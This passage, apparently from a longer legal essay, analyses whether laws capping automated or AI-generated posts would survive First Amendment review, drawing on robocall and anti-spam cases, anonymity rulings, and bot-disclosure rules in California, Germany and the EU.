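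In 2015 Congress exempted calls collecting debts backed by the federal government from its ban on robocalls to mobile phones, and political consultants argued that the exemption made the whole ban unconstitutional. According to FIRE's *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants, Inc* (2020), a summary by a free-speech group, six justices held that the exemption violated the First Amendment, and seven voted to remove it and keep the ban. The exemption was unconstitutional because it favoured speech made to collect government debt, according to the extracts from Brett Kavanaugh's opinion in Congressional Digest's *Barr v. AAPC*. Shanor's *Fractured court rules in favor of political consultants in First Amendment challenge* explains that the consultants won the constitutional argument but still could not make their calls.

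Under the ruling, if a state exempted weather alerts from law A's cap of 50 posts a day, a challenger might persuade a court that the exemption was unconstitutional. The court might then strike down only the exemption, so that the cap applied to the weather office too. Whether it did so would depend on the state's rules for keeping the rest of a statute when part of it is struck down.

### Artificial voices

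In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls that imitated President Joe Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FCC Declares AI Robocalls Subject to Federal Telemarketing Regulation* (2024), the Federal Communications Commission had already asked the public how AI affected robocalls, and 26 state attorneys general had responded. In February the commission ruled unanimously that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The commission said in its news release (FCC, 2024) that the ruling would give state attorneys general new tools against the people behind such calls.

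The headline on the release overstated the ruling by calling AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal. Inside Global Tech's *FCC Confirms TCPA Artificial or Prerecorded Voice Restrictions Apply to AI Technologies* (2024) explains that the calls remain lawful with consent, which must be in writing for telemarketing. The ruling also covers calls in which a live agent controls the artificial voice to make it seem that the agent is speaking. A state that took the same approach to posts would cover more than automated speech as defined here, because a person might have chosen every word.

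Later rulings have weakened the commission's authority but not the ban. In McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson (2025), the Supreme Court held that trial judges in private lawsuits need not accept the commission's reading of the 1991 law. Some judges have since decided that text messages are not telephone calls under the law's do-not-call provisions, while others have disagreed. In February 2026 the federal appeals court in New Orleans held that spoken consent is enough for recorded sales calls, despite the commission's rule. A judge could likewise reject the commission's view of AI voices, though it would be odd to hold that a cloned voice is not artificial. These disputes concern the meaning of the statute, not whether a state may limit automated calls.

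In June 2025 a jury acquitted Steve Kramer, the consultant who had commissioned the New Hampshire calls, of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate. The commission had already fined him $6 million for disguising where the calls came from.

### Bulk email

Virginia once made it a crime to falsify the routing information of unsolicited bulk email, and a felony if the email went to more than 10,000 recipients in a day, 100,000 in 30 days or a million in a year. Jeremy Jaynes, a spammer in North Carolina, passed the daily threshold on three days in July 2003 and received a nine-year prison sentence.

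In Jaynes v. Commonwealth (2008), the Virginia Supreme Court unanimously struck down the state's anti-spam statute. The court reasoned that email protocols require a sender to supply an address and a domain name, so a sender can stay anonymous only by falsifying them. Because the law covered all bulk email, including political and religious messages, it criminalized anonymous political speech. The court noted that the law would have applied to the Federalist Papers, which were published under a pen name, if they had been sent by email. A law limited to commercial or fraudulent email might have survived.

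Jaynes shows that a law that restricts more speech than it should is still invalid even if it has a high threshold. The defect was in the law's rule about false information, so the decision does not rule out counting messages. But a limit per person similarly burdens anonymity, because someone who sends 40 political emails under a pen name may have to prove that another 9,000 came from somebody else.

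### Tam's limit on engagement

Tam's proposal relies on the concert case but limits something different from law A. A platform would set a maximum amount of engagement for each post, counting likes and shares, and stop promoting the post when it reached that level. Tam does not say what the maximum should be, but it would be the same for every post, whether true or false and whether written by a person or a program.

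She compares a platform to a park where everyone may speak, but an unseen overlord hands megaphones to some visitors and makes others whisper. Robots can get megaphones by learning what pleases the overlord. In her view, the platform sets a post's volume, not the person who wrote it, so lowering the volume silences nobody. Her proposal is therefore closer than law A to New York's rule for the bandshell.

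Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has published a graph showing that people engage more with posts as they come closer to breaking the company's rules. Meta trained software to find such posts and show them to fewer people. Tam would instead limit high engagement directly, for the practical reason that a computer can measure it without judging what a post says.

But a post can be popular without being harmful. Suppose 1,000 posts in 100,000 are close to the line, and 20 percent of these become very popular, compared with 2 percent of the rest. A limit on popular posts would then catch 200 posts near the line and 1,980 ordinary ones. Tam's own examples include the footballer Lionel Messi's post about winning the World Cup, which received more than 75 million likes. Under the second part of the test, a challenger could argue that most of the burden does nothing to reduce harm.

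Tam can answer that very uneven amplification is harmful in itself, whatever the post's content. She describes a video, published by the activist James O'Keefe in November 2020, containing a false allegation about postal ballots in Pennsylvania. More than 81,000 Twitter users interacted with his posts, producing over 122,000 tweets, almost the entire discussion of the subject. A limit would have left people free to discuss postal voting in other posts. But it would have stopped some of them from sharing material they had chosen to share, though the platform's software had helped put it in front of them.

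Tam's proposal does little about flooding, because ten thousand differently worded posts with 200 likes each could all stay below a limit that Messi's post would break. She recognises that people would evade the limit by posting near copies, and suggests that platforms use matching software and language models to trace them. Tracing them this way would require some of the judgments about meaning that her proposal was meant to avoid.

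### The size of the audience

Buckley is the obvious objection to Tam's proposal, because the justices counted audience size among the things that a spending cap wrongly reduces. Tam does not discuss the case, but the best available answer to it is her lengthy argument that popular speakers would still have ample other ways to reach people. Taylor Swift has more than 283 million followers on Instagram, but she also has a website and can easily get on television. Tam adds that newsworthy events reach the public through many outlets, and that a story that depends on one post deserves some suspicion.

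Tam's answer works less well for people nobody has heard of. In May 2020 a 17-year-old bystander, Darnella Frazier, filmed the police killing of George Floyd and posted the video on Facebook. Tam would want such a video to reach the public through news organisations, but editors often learn what matters from what people are already sharing. If a limit had stopped the video from spreading early on, they might have noticed it later or not at all.

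The concert case and Buckley are easier to reconcile if one compares how much of a speaker's communication each rule covered. New York controlled the sound at one bandshell, while the 1974 spending caps applied to nearly every way of reaching voters. A limit on one website would be closer to the bandshell rule. Law A is closer to the spending caps because it adds up a person's posts across all large platforms.

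### Rules aimed at machines

A rule that applies only to automated accounts treats one class of speakers worse than the rest. The Supreme Court accepted such a distinction in TikTok v. Garland (2025), when it upheld a law that would ban the app in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied, but found the law content-neutral even though it named TikTok, because Congress was worried that China could collect data on 170 million American users. They held that the app's size and its exposure to control by a foreign adversary justified treating it differently. The Court had reasoned similarly about cable companies in Turner.

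A state could argue that automated accounts are special because one person can run thousands of them at almost no cost. That ability is closely connected to the harm, and an official can check for automation without reading a post. The robocall rulings also support this argument, since judges accepted rules that single out a technology.

The TikTok ruling calls for caution. The justices called it narrow and said that a law aimed at any other speaker would need its own analysis. Neil Gorsuch agreed with the outcome but had serious reservations about calling the law neutral. *The Right to Access Foreign Communicative Infrastructure* (Arun, 2026) argues that foreign social media platforms are places for speech and association and need different treatment from other foreign infrastructure. More importantly, the government's concern about data would have been the same if TikTok had carried no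 speech, whereas a cap on posts responds to a harm that speech itself causes.

The comparison with noise is weakest where the harm depends on what is said. A sound truck wakes a baby whether it is playing a hymn or a speech about taxes, so the city can call the sound a nuisance without considering the words. But whether a post that exceeds a volume limit is a nuisance depends on whether the reader finds it worthless or useful. The state can reply that every post takes up space and time regardless of its value, as every robocall does. That is true of unsolicited messages in someone's inbox, but less clearly true of posts in a public feed.

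Opponents will also say that a cap on automated posts ignores spam that people type themselves. That objection became weaker in 2025, when the Supreme Court said in a case about age checks on pornographic websites that under intermediate scrutiny the First Amendment imposes "no freestanding underinclusiveness limitation". The law firm Benesch reads this as allowing legislatures to deal with a problem in stages. A challenger could still use the omission of human spam as evidence that the state's real purpose was different, for instance if most of the bots supported one party.

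### Listeners who can look away

The Trenton listener Justice Reed described could not shut out the sound truck. A ringing telephone is nearly as intrusive, because its owner has to look at it before deciding to ignore it. People open a social media feed by choice, and they can scroll past a post in a second.

In Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on mailing unsolicited advertisements for contraceptives, partly because recipients could throw them away. Scrolling past unwanted machine-generated posts takes less effort, so users can probably be expected to do it.

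Scrolling is a poor remedy when there are thousands of posts, though, and a user who mutes one automated account may meet the same message from 50 others. Easterbrook made a similar point about the do-not-call list, which many callers disregard or are exempt from, and he took it as a reason to let states regulate the calling technology instead. The state's interest in preventing noise also extends beyond the home, since the concert case protected people sitting in a park. But those people lost quiet, which people don't seek in a busy feed. Users of a feed lose the chance to find other posts, and limiting volume for that reason relies on the marketplace rationale, with the same constitutional problems.

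Some listeners are captive. A council clerk who has to process every comment on a rent ordinance can't throw 9,000 of them away unread. When the state limits how many comments one person may file, it is protecting its own proceedings, and the limit resembles the three minutes that many councils allow each speaker at meetings.

### Other ways to speak

Under law A, someone who wants to publish 60 posts a day can type them by hand, which is a fully adequate alternative. But suppose a tenants' group with three volunteers has been using agents to answer 2,000 questions a day in public replies. Law A allows the agents to send 150. If each volunteer types 12 replies an hour for eight hours, they add 288, for a total of 438. The group can still reply in the same channel, but at 22 percent of its earlier volume it has lost most of its audience.

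Judges sometimes take cost into account. In City of Ladue v. Gilleo (1994), the Supreme Court struck down a Missouri town's ban on most signs at homes, even though residents could still use leaflets, telephone calls and newspaper advertisements. It found that nothing adequately replaced a yard sign, which is cheap and shows whose opinion it is. The low cost of automated posts would help an opponent of law A, but such posts usually don't show whose opinion they express, and Reed gave low cost no weight in the Trenton case.

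The alternative must also reach the speaker's intended audience. *Respecting Listeners' Autonomy*, an article in the Southern California Law Review, argues that the time, place and manner test implies a general right to choose one's audience, though a strong enough government interest can outweigh it. A tenants' group that wants to answer questions where tenants ask them gains little from being allowed to print a leaflet instead. The right does not include making unwilling people listen, so it protects public replies better than unrequested messages.

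### Applying the test to the model laws

Law C fails the first part of the test because it covers only campaigning. A court struck down South Carolina's robocall law for similarly singling out political calls, and a rule that covered only campaign posts would face the same strict scrutiny.

Law A could pass the first part if its sponsors cited only congestion as their reason and exempted no posts based on subject. The second part is much harder to pass, because the law blocks useful posts along with spam and works only against floods from a few senders. The state would also have to show why milder measures, such as labels on automated accounts, had failed or would fail. On the third part, the state could reasonably argue that people can still type their own posts, though this doesn't hold for those who depend on software to speak at any scale.

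Law D comes closer to turning down the sound, especially when a platform slows recommendations and leaves posts in place. But the platform can object that the state is rearranging its feed. Tam responds that even if a feed is the platform's own protected speech, the state may still regulate its manner. That is correct as a general statement of law, but it doesn't settle whether a rule about what a platform recommends concerns only manner. A regulator who could decide which accounts to slow would also have the kind of discretion the justices condemned in Lockport.

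The robocall cases support law B. It depends on what recipients have asked for, so nobody has to read a message to apply it, and it protects people from interruptions they did not choose. It is also milder than the laws that courts have upheld, because Indiana and Congress require consent for the first robocall, while law B lets each sender reach a set number of strangers every day. Senders can also ask people to opt in, publish their views openly or have a person write.

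The state's position is strongest for calls and texts. Email and direct messages interrupt people less, and a judge might compare them to the mail in Bolger, so the state would need evidence that they take up enough of people's time to justify a limit. Congress has been more cautious about email than about calls. Under the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003, a business may send marketing email until the recipient asks it to stop. Law B would go further and limit political and charitable messages too, and its drafters would need a way to count them without forcing every sender to give up a pen name.

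## The case for leaving volume unregulated

Many free-speech lawyers and advocacy groups would tell a legislature to drop laws A to D. In the United States they include the free-speech group FIRE, the think tank TechFreedom, the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, and Daphne Keller, who directs work on platform regulation at Stanford Law School. They have written mostly against AI labels, deepfake bans and rules for platforms rather than caps on volume, but their reasons also apply to caps, because a cap would block lawful speech that a label only marks.

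### Cheap speech for people without money

Bots on social media often carry the words of real people, as Jamie Lee Williams, then a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, stressed in an essay on bot labels for the Knight First Amendment Institute. *I Smell a Bot*, an article in the Houston Law Review, explains that bots are both useful and troublesome because they "amplify the power and efficiency of a single person". People without staff or money have the most to gain from this amplification.

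Suppose a tenants' group has one organiser, and a landlords' association can pay 100 people to write. With software, either side can answer all 20,000 tenants in a city. Now suppose a law limits each side to 50 automated posts a day. The organiser can type another 96 by hand, while the association's staff can type 9,600. The association then has 9,650 posts to her 146, a lead of about 66 to 1, because the law capped the one tool both sides could afford.

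However, cheap software helps the richer side too. If the association's agents post 50 replies for every one of the organiser's, someone who reads ten replies at random has about a one in five chance of seeing hers. The argument that cheap software helps poorer speakers is good when speakers answer different people, but much weaker when they compete for the same readers' attention.

Bartholdi, who works for TechFreedom, adds that a burden on a speaker also falls on the audience. He cites Smith v. California (1959), in which the Supreme Court overturned a Los Angeles bookseller's conviction for stocking an obscene book. If sellers were liable for every book they stocked, they would stock fewer, and readers would lose lawful books too. Similarly, a tenant loses something if law A leaves their question unanswered, although a tenant who can't find the answer among 10,000 posts also loses something.

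### Filters and counterspeech

In Martin v. Struthers (1943), the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio town's ban on ringing doorbells to hand out leaflets. The justices objected that the town had substituted its judgment for each householder's. Bartholdi relies on this case too. The same reasoning suggests that people who dislike automated posts should mute them rather than have them removed for everyone.

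Keller (2025), in *Regulated Democracy and Regulated Speech*, also prefers tools that let users control what they see. She quotes United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group (2000), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that had pushed sexual cable channels into late-night hours, because any household could ask its cable company to block them. Fewer than one subscriber in 200 had asked, but the Court did not accept this as proof that blocking had failed, since parents might not have known about it or might not have wanted it. Courts would probably not accept low use of a bot filter as proof that the filter had failed either.

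Platforms already filter accounts on a huge scale. According to *AB 410* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill on bots, Meta acted against 1.4 billion accounts in the last quarter of 2024 and still estimated that about 3 percent of accounts were fake. The analysis also describes researchers who used models like ChatGPT to run accounts that platforms neither detected nor removed. Most of the 1,000 people in their study could not tell the bots' posts from human ones.

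FIRE's *Wave of state-level AI bills raise First Amendment problems* argues against AI laws partly on the ground that no reliable technology can detect AI-made media. If so, filters that depend on detection will be unreliable too, which weakens the case for using them instead of volume limits. Opponents of limits can fairly reply that mistakes do less harm in a filter, because a user who accidentally hides a human post misses one post, while a state that makes the same mistake silences the author for everybody. Users can also filter without detecting AI, by reading only accounts they follow, though this makes it harder for unknown speakers to find an audience.

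FIRE also believes open debate counters deception better than legislation can. A small group could use its own agents to answer a flood of posts. Their replies may correct a false claim, but they add to the noise that worried Hurwitz.

### Enforcement against critics

Keller worries most that the powers one party creates will pass to the other. A 2021 bill in Congress would have stripped platforms of legal immunity for medical misinformation and let the health secretary define the term. By 2025 the secretary was Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines. Keller also describes how Brendan Carr, the chair of the Federal Communications Commission, threatened NBC's licence over Kamala Harris's appearance on a comedy show.

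Officials could enforce a cap on volume selectively, even though they would only have to count posts, not judge whether a post is misinformation. If 10,000 accounts exceed the limit and an agency can pursue only 100, it could choose 100 critics of the government, all of whom had broken the law.

Courts offer limited protection against selective enforcement. In the early 1980s, more than half a million American men had not registered for the draft. The government prosecuted only those who had announced their refusal or whom other people had reported. David Wayte, who had written to officials that he would not register, argued that the government was punishing him for his protest. The Supreme Court upheld the prosecution in Wayte v. United States (1985) because he had not shown that this was the government's purpose.

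Private complaints create a similar risk. An early version of California's bot law would have given platforms 72 hours to decide whether an account reported by users was a bot. Williams compared this to American copyright law, under which platforms tend to remove whatever someone complains about. Political candidates and a president of Ecuador have used that law to remove material they disliked. California's legislators dropped the 72-hour provision.

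Supporters of regulation can reply that a government determined to punish critics doesn't need a bot law. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (Mei, 2026) lists Trump administration actions that relied on other powers, including barring the Associated Press from press events and starting deportation proceedings over online speech. Mei expects courts to strike down most rules on how platforms moderate content, and fears that the First Amendment is becoming "a generalized veto on governance itself". But officials' ability to punish critics with existing powers is a poor reason to give them another.

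A better reply is to take enforcement away from officials. The robocall law lets people who receive illegal calls sue the caller themselves, and law B could work the same way. Law A could not easily do so, because nobody in particular receives someone's fifty-first public post.

### Counting people without naming them

A law that limits posts per person threatens the right to speak anonymously, because a platform or an agency has to know which accounts belong to whom. In Talley v. California (1960), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that required every handbill to carry the names and addresses of the people behind it. Manuel Talley had handed out leaflets urging a boycott of businesses that denied minorities equal job opportunities. In McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission (1995), the Court sided with Margaret McIntyre, whom Ohio had fined $100 for distributing unsigned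 leaflets against a school tax. Justice John Paul Stevens called anonymity "a shield from the tyranny of the majority".

Williams argued that bot laws would erode anonymity even if they never mentioned names, and listed journalists, transgender people and survivors of domestic violence among those who rely on pseudonyms. To stop one person from running many bots, platforms would ask the owners of suspicious accounts to prove their identity, and people mislabelled as bots would have to do so too. People who dictate their posts are at risk of being mislabelled because platforms look for bots partly by checking for human mouse and keyboard patterns.

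A state could answer that a count is private, whereas Los Angeles and Ohio made people print their names on what they handed out. That difference may not be enough, because in 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a village ordinance that made door-to-door canvassers register for a free permit. The justices weighed the loss of anonymity against the village even though canvassers show their faces to everyone they visit. A register of accounts would also attract hackers and government subpoenas. Systems that confirm a user is one real person without revealing who it is might ease the problem.

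The right to anonymity has limits, especially near elections. Stevens accepted that preventing fraud might justify a narrower rule than Ohio's, and the Court has upheld laws requiring disclosure of campaign spending. These rulings give more support to identifying the people who pay for automated campaigning than to law A's year-round tally.

### Fraud law and narrow disclosure

FIRE points out that using AI does not make an illegal act legal. States can already punish fraud, defamation and the commercial use of someone's name or likeness without permission, and FIRE wants them to enforce those laws before writing new ones. This approach works when the speech is deceptive. A landlord who invents 1,000 tenants to defeat a rent ordinance may be committing fraud, depending on what he gains. But if he files 1,000 comments in his own name, he deceives nobody, and the council still has to read them.

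FIRE also opposes blanket AI labels as compelled speech and warns that they make honest users look deceptive. The Electronic Frontier Foundation has been more open to disclosure. Williams thought California's bot law, SB 1001, was a good template because it is narrow.

SB 1001 took effect in July 2019. It forbids using a bot to mislead someone in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of a message and so influence a sale or a vote in an election. Anyone who discloses the bot avoids liability. The law covers only platforms with at least 10 million monthly American visitors, and it makes the bot's user liable, not the platform. *I Smell a Bot* notes that to claim a bot's posts as their own speech, defendants may have to admit to controlling it, which could help to prove that they meant to deceive.

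AB 410 would have extended SB 1001's disclosure duty to nearly all autonomous bots that people could mistake for humans, whatever their purpose. It also proposed fines and named officials to enforce the law, which SB 1001 does not do. The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that a blanket disclosure requirement serves no significant interest and violates the First Amendment. The committee found both claims debatable, since a bot could still discuss anything as long as it disclosed that it was a bot. The bill has been in committee since 29 August 2025 (California Legislature, *Assembly Bill No. 410*, 2025).

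Germany has a broader rule in its Interstate Media Treaty, an agreement among the 16 states that took effect in November 2020. The official text in Bayern.Recht's *MStV* requires a clearly legible notice on automated posts when the account looks as though a person runs it. The rule applies to posts on any subject, whether or not anyone intends to deceive. It also covers software that sends messages somebody wrote in advance.

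Platforms in Germany must ensure that bots are labeled. Busch and Oster (2026) call this duty too vague in *Handlungsempfehlungen zum Gutachten „Verantwortung digitaler Intermediäre für Inhalte und Medienvielfalt“*, their recommendations to the country's media regulators. It has no procedure for reporting suspicious accounts and none for people whom a platform wrongly treats as bots, which was also Williams's concern. A draft amendment, printed in the Senat von Berlin's *Neunter Staatsvertrag zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge* (2026), leaves the label rule unchanged. It would let regulators use software to search online content, including content with restricted access, for breaches of the treaty, though a person would have to check each result. The states plan to sign it by January 2027.

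Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires companies to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that a recent amendment postponed the act's rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 but left this duty in place. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list social media bots among the systems covered. They also call for an AI agent to reveal on whose behalf it is acting, a demand that would raise the McIntyre problem in the United States.

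Article 50 also requires organisations and professionals to label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. People using AI for purely personal purposes don't have to label their posts, but the company behind their software still has its own duties, such as marking AI output in a machine-readable form. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that older systems had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking duty. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL.

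The three laws treat the same conduct quite differently.

| Conduct | California | Germany | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| A landlord's AI bot poses as a tenant and argues with residents about a rent ordinance before the council | No duty, as there is no sale or election | Label | Disclosure |
| A campaign's simple script posts 10,000 prewritten messages from fake personal accounts before an election | Disclosure, if the campaign means to deceive voters | Label | No duty, as a simple script is not an AI system |
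| A weather office's AI posts storm alerts under the office's name without human review | No duty | No duty, as the account doesn't look like a person's | Label |

### What labels cannot do about quantity

None of these laws limits how much a bot may post. A reader who takes one second to notice a label and move on would need two and a half hours to get past 9,000 labelled posts. *I Smell a Bot* concludes that transparency alone may be inadequate in the long run, and notes the criticism that transparency leaves users to do the work.

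Labels can also mislead when some operators ignore them. Suppose people write 1,000 posts and bots write 9,000, and operators label 6,000 of the bot posts. People then wrote one in four of the unlabelled posts, compared with one in ten of all posts, but a reader who takes a missing label as proof of a human author will still be wrong three times out of four. FIRE objects to AI labels in general on this ground, warning that bad actors will evade them and seem more credible as a result.

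Labels are more useful against volume when software can read them, because a platform or a user can then hide all labelled posts at once. The EU's machine-readable marks could help, but the Commission only encourages platforms to preserve them, and posts from a script that doesn't use AI need not carry them. Williams, who favoured a narrow label, conceded that labels would not stop foreign propaganda, prevent people from gaming recommendation software or help platforms find hidden bots any faster.

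### How opponents would treat the model laws

Opponents have most reason to reject Law A, because it requires someone to link accounts to people and lets officials choose which of thousands of violators to pursue. Its supporters' best reply is that a single sender can flood a forum before any filter catches up, but a forum can limit posts without involving the state, as X does.

Law C restricts political speech directly. Its opponents have strong support in NRSC v. FEC, which held that Congress may not decide how much political speech is too much.

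Keller's approach would replace law D with a setting that each user controls. If a platform mistook a person for a bot, that person would lose reach only with users who had turned the setting on.

Law B comes closest to something they could accept, because it concerns messages to particular people, but it sets one limit for everybody, including those who would welcome a stranger's message. Rowan v. Post Office Department (1970), in which the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that let householders order a company to stop sending them mail, offers an alternative that fits their view better. A version of law B that let each person refuse automated messages would leave the decision with the recipient. That version would not help a council that has to accept comments from everyone.

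## Whether automated output is protected speech

Most of the argument against laws A to D depends on the assumption that a cap on automated posts restricts somebody's protected speech. A legislature needs only a rational reason to regulate something outside the First Amendment, such as the number of taxis in a city. In FCC v. Beach Communications (1993), a dispute about cable television rules, the Supreme Court said that lawmakers may rely on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". If a cap restricted no protected speech, a state could limit automated posts to 50 a day without explaining why it rejected 500, or why spam filters would not be enough.

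If automated output were not protected speech, government could regulate its content as well as its volume. FIRE, a free-speech group, warned in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that government would gain "almost limitless power" over what AI systems may tell people. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* gives a critic's example of a rule that chatbots may recognise only two genders. A theory that let a state cap bots for the sake of readers might also let it silence only the bots that criticise the governor. Courts could perhaps prevent that by extending R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul (1992), in which the Supreme Court held that government may not take sides even when it regulates "fighting words", a class of insults that the First Amendment doesn't protect.

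### The argument that nobody is speaking

In *AI outputs are not protected speech* (2024), law professor Peter Salib argues in detail that protected speech needs a speaker who has First Amendment rights and is communicating something, and that there is no such speaker when a chatbot produces text.

An AI system has no constitutional rights. A federal appeals court rejected a similar claim about an animal in 1983, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit Analyzes First Amendment Protection for AI Chatbots in Civil Case*. The owners of Blackie, a cat they exhibited as able to talk, had objected to paying for a business licence. The court held that Blackie was not a person and had no right to free speech.

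In Salib's view, the company that built the system isn't speaking either, because it didn't set out to say anything in particular. A video game designer writes rules that tell a story, whereas an AI company wants a system that can discuss anything, including subjects its engineers know nothing about and opinions they would reject. The system develops its own rules as it trains on huge amounts of text, so the engineers can't reliably predict its answers. They can steer it afterwards by rating its output, but Salib compares this to teaching good values to an unruly child, whose words are still not her parents' words.

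Salib thinks a chatbot's answer isn't the user's speech either. He reasons that people ask a chatbot questions to get something they didn't already have in mind, so the answer is no more their speech than a human friend's answer would be. He also denies that a corporation can claim the output as its own speech, because corporations have speech rights only through the people in them.

People have a First Amendment interest in hearing what AI systems produce and in using these systems as tools for their own speech. Each interest brings some protection, so a court could choose among several tests.

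| How a court classifies the output | What the state needs to justify a cap |
|---|---|
| Protected speech, under a cap that depends on subject | A compelling interest and the least restrictive means |
| Protected speech, under a neutral cap | An important interest, without burdening much more speech than necessary |
| A tool for making speech | The same as for a neutral cap on protected speech |
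| Unprotected speech that people have an interest in hearing | A legitimate, good-faith reason |
| Something outside the First Amendment | Any rational reason |

If a court treats automated posting as a tool, law A faces intermediate scrutiny. It would probably face the same scrutiny anyway, so the theory probably gives a neutral cap little help.

The state would gain more if a court considered only the listeners' interest. The Supreme Court applied a lenient test to that interest in Kleindienst v. Mandel (1972), in which American academics wanted to hear a Belgian Marxist whom the government had kept out of the country. The Court recognised their interest but asked only whether the government had a legitimate and genuine reason to exclude him. Judges defer heavily to the government on who may enter the country. They deferred much less in Lamont, which concerned a restriction on communist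 material that Americans received by mail from abroad, and a cap on posts is closer to that restriction.

Salib was writing about safety laws that would stop AI systems from helping people make weapons or attack computer networks. A judge who agrees that AI-generated instructions for a nerve agent are no one's message may hesitate to say the same of 200 posts about rent. Salib's argument about users fits someone who asks a question better than someone who tells software what to argue and publishes the result under her own name. He thought it nearly impossible to make a system reliably express one's own thoughts, but that claim is much less convincing now that agents can follow detailed instructions through long tasks.

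### A test from copyright law

*Of Slop and Swarms*, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, proposes deciding case by case whether automated output is protected speech. It starts with Steven Thaler, who tried to register an AI-generated picture with the US Copyright Office and named his machine as its author. The office refused, and a federal appeals court agreed that an author must be human. The essay would apply the office's reasoning to speech by asking how much a person contributed to the expression and how predictably the output followed from that contribution.

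The first question comes from a court case about a photograph of Oscar Wilde. A printing company copied the photograph in the 1880s and argued that nobody owned it because a camera had made it. The Supreme Court disagreed because the photographer had posed Wilde and chosen his clothes and the draperies. On predictability, the essay contrasts a digital paintbrush, which puts colour where the artist moves it, with a system that turns a sentence into a picture the user could not have foreseen.

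The Knight essay applies the test to four people:

- A journalist writes an opinion piece and uses AI to tighten the prose and check the grammar. She passes.
- An artist tries hundreds of prompts, picks from the results and arranges them. The selection and arrangement pass, but the separate images do not.
- A campaign worker sends out a swarm of agents that write, post and refine thousands of messages. She contributes nothing to any particular message and can't predict them, so she fails.
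- A publisher puts out hundreds of AI-written articles a day with hardly any human review. It presumably fails, unless its reviewers can show that they made real editorial choices.

To protect people who can't afford a long lawsuit, the essay suggests that drafts or chat logs showing a meaningful contribution should create a presumption in the speaker's favour. Output produced faster than anyone could meaningfully oversee would create a presumption against the speaker.

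That second presumption does little to support law A. Someone who takes 30 seconds to check a post can check 50 in 25 minutes and 960 in a working day. Law A's limit is therefore far below the pace at which human oversight becomes impossible, and a state that relied on the essay would have trouble defending it.

Copyright is also a doubtful model, because it determines who owns a work, not whether the state can ban it. Anyone may still publish Thaler's picture after the office refuses to register it, but if a court decides that the picture isn't speech, the state may be able to ban it. Plenty of material is free to copy and still protected from censorship. For example, nobody owns the fact that a council voted 5 to 4, but a law against reporting the vote would plainly violate the First Amendment.

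Barthold points out that Jackson Pollock didn't know exactly where his paint would land, and that no librarian knows every opinion on the shelves. The Pollock example shows that unpredictability alone can't disqualify output from protection. But Barthold would ask only whether a human made a choice somewhere in the chain and whether the result is expressive. That test is too generous for swarms, because someone always chose to switch the software on.

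### The people who read it

Lemley, Henderson and Volokh (2023) make the best-known argument for protection in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*. They are inclined to protect generated text on three grounds: the rights of the companies that create the systems, users' right to speak, and users' right to listen. They think the last is the strongest. They compare AI output with advertising, corporate speech and foreign propaganda, all of which courts protect largely because listeners may gain something from them.

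Suppose a tenant asks in a public forum whether her landlord may raise the rent mid-lease, and a legal-aid group's agent replies. The answer is just as useful to her if a program wrote it. Barthold also cites Stanley v. Georgia (1969), in which the Supreme Court overturned a man's conviction for keeping obscene films at home. The films were unprotected, but he still had a right to watch them there.

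*Of Slop and Swarms* replies that the older cases involved human speakers. A person may enjoy whale song without having a constitutional right to hear it, and one court has refused to recognise a right to listen to captive monkeys. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly argues that the crash of a falling tree isn't speech merely because somebody hears it. These comparisons seem weak for text because, unlike whale song, a generated answer can tell a tenant what her lease means, in the language that people use to argue with each other. The procedural argument in *Of Slop and Swarms* is stronger. In Murthy v. Missouri (2024), the Supreme Court rejected a broad claim that social media users could sue over restrictions on other people's posts because they wanted to read them. A challenger to a cap would need to identify particular output and a real connection to it, such as a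 subscription to an agent's daily summary of council business.

Barthold also argues that AI companies speak through their choices of training data and rules. When Google's image generator drew Black Nazis in 2024, people blamed Google, which changed the system. The episode is good evidence that companies shape their products' output. This argument matters less for a cap on posts, because limiting a customer to 50 automated posts a day leaves the company free to train its model as it likes. Even Mei, who fears that courts are turning the First Amendment into a veto on government, concludes that the amendment applies to AI-generated content.

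A theory that protects speech for the audience's sake can also justify regulating it for the same reason. In *Robotic Speakers and Human Listeners*, Helen Norton accepts that software without intentions can produce speech worth protecting, but observes that speech that is plentiful and easy to produce is sometimes bad for listeners. Listeners' interests also conflict, as when some people enjoy watching harassment that harms a stranger.

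Norton would protect automated speech when it is valuable to listeners and let the state guard them against coercion, deception and discrimination. Her one specific proposal would let the state require software-generated speech to disclose its origin, since people judge a message partly by its source. She thinks anonymity generally benefits speakers and disadvantages listeners, with exceptions such as whistle-blowers who fear retaliation. She doesn't propose a cap on volume. Her reasoning could support one if the amount of automated speech kept listeners from finding what they wanted, but the state would have to defend that marketplace rationale with evidence.

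### What judges have said

In the Supreme Court case Moody v. NetChoice, Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority but wrote separately about algorithms that remove posts. She said that if people at a platform decide to exclude posts promoting a certain candidate and build an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects that decision, even if the algorithm does most of the deleting with nobody checking. She then considered owners who "hand the reins to an AI tool" and tell it to remove hateful content. She asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice if a language model decides what counts as hateful.

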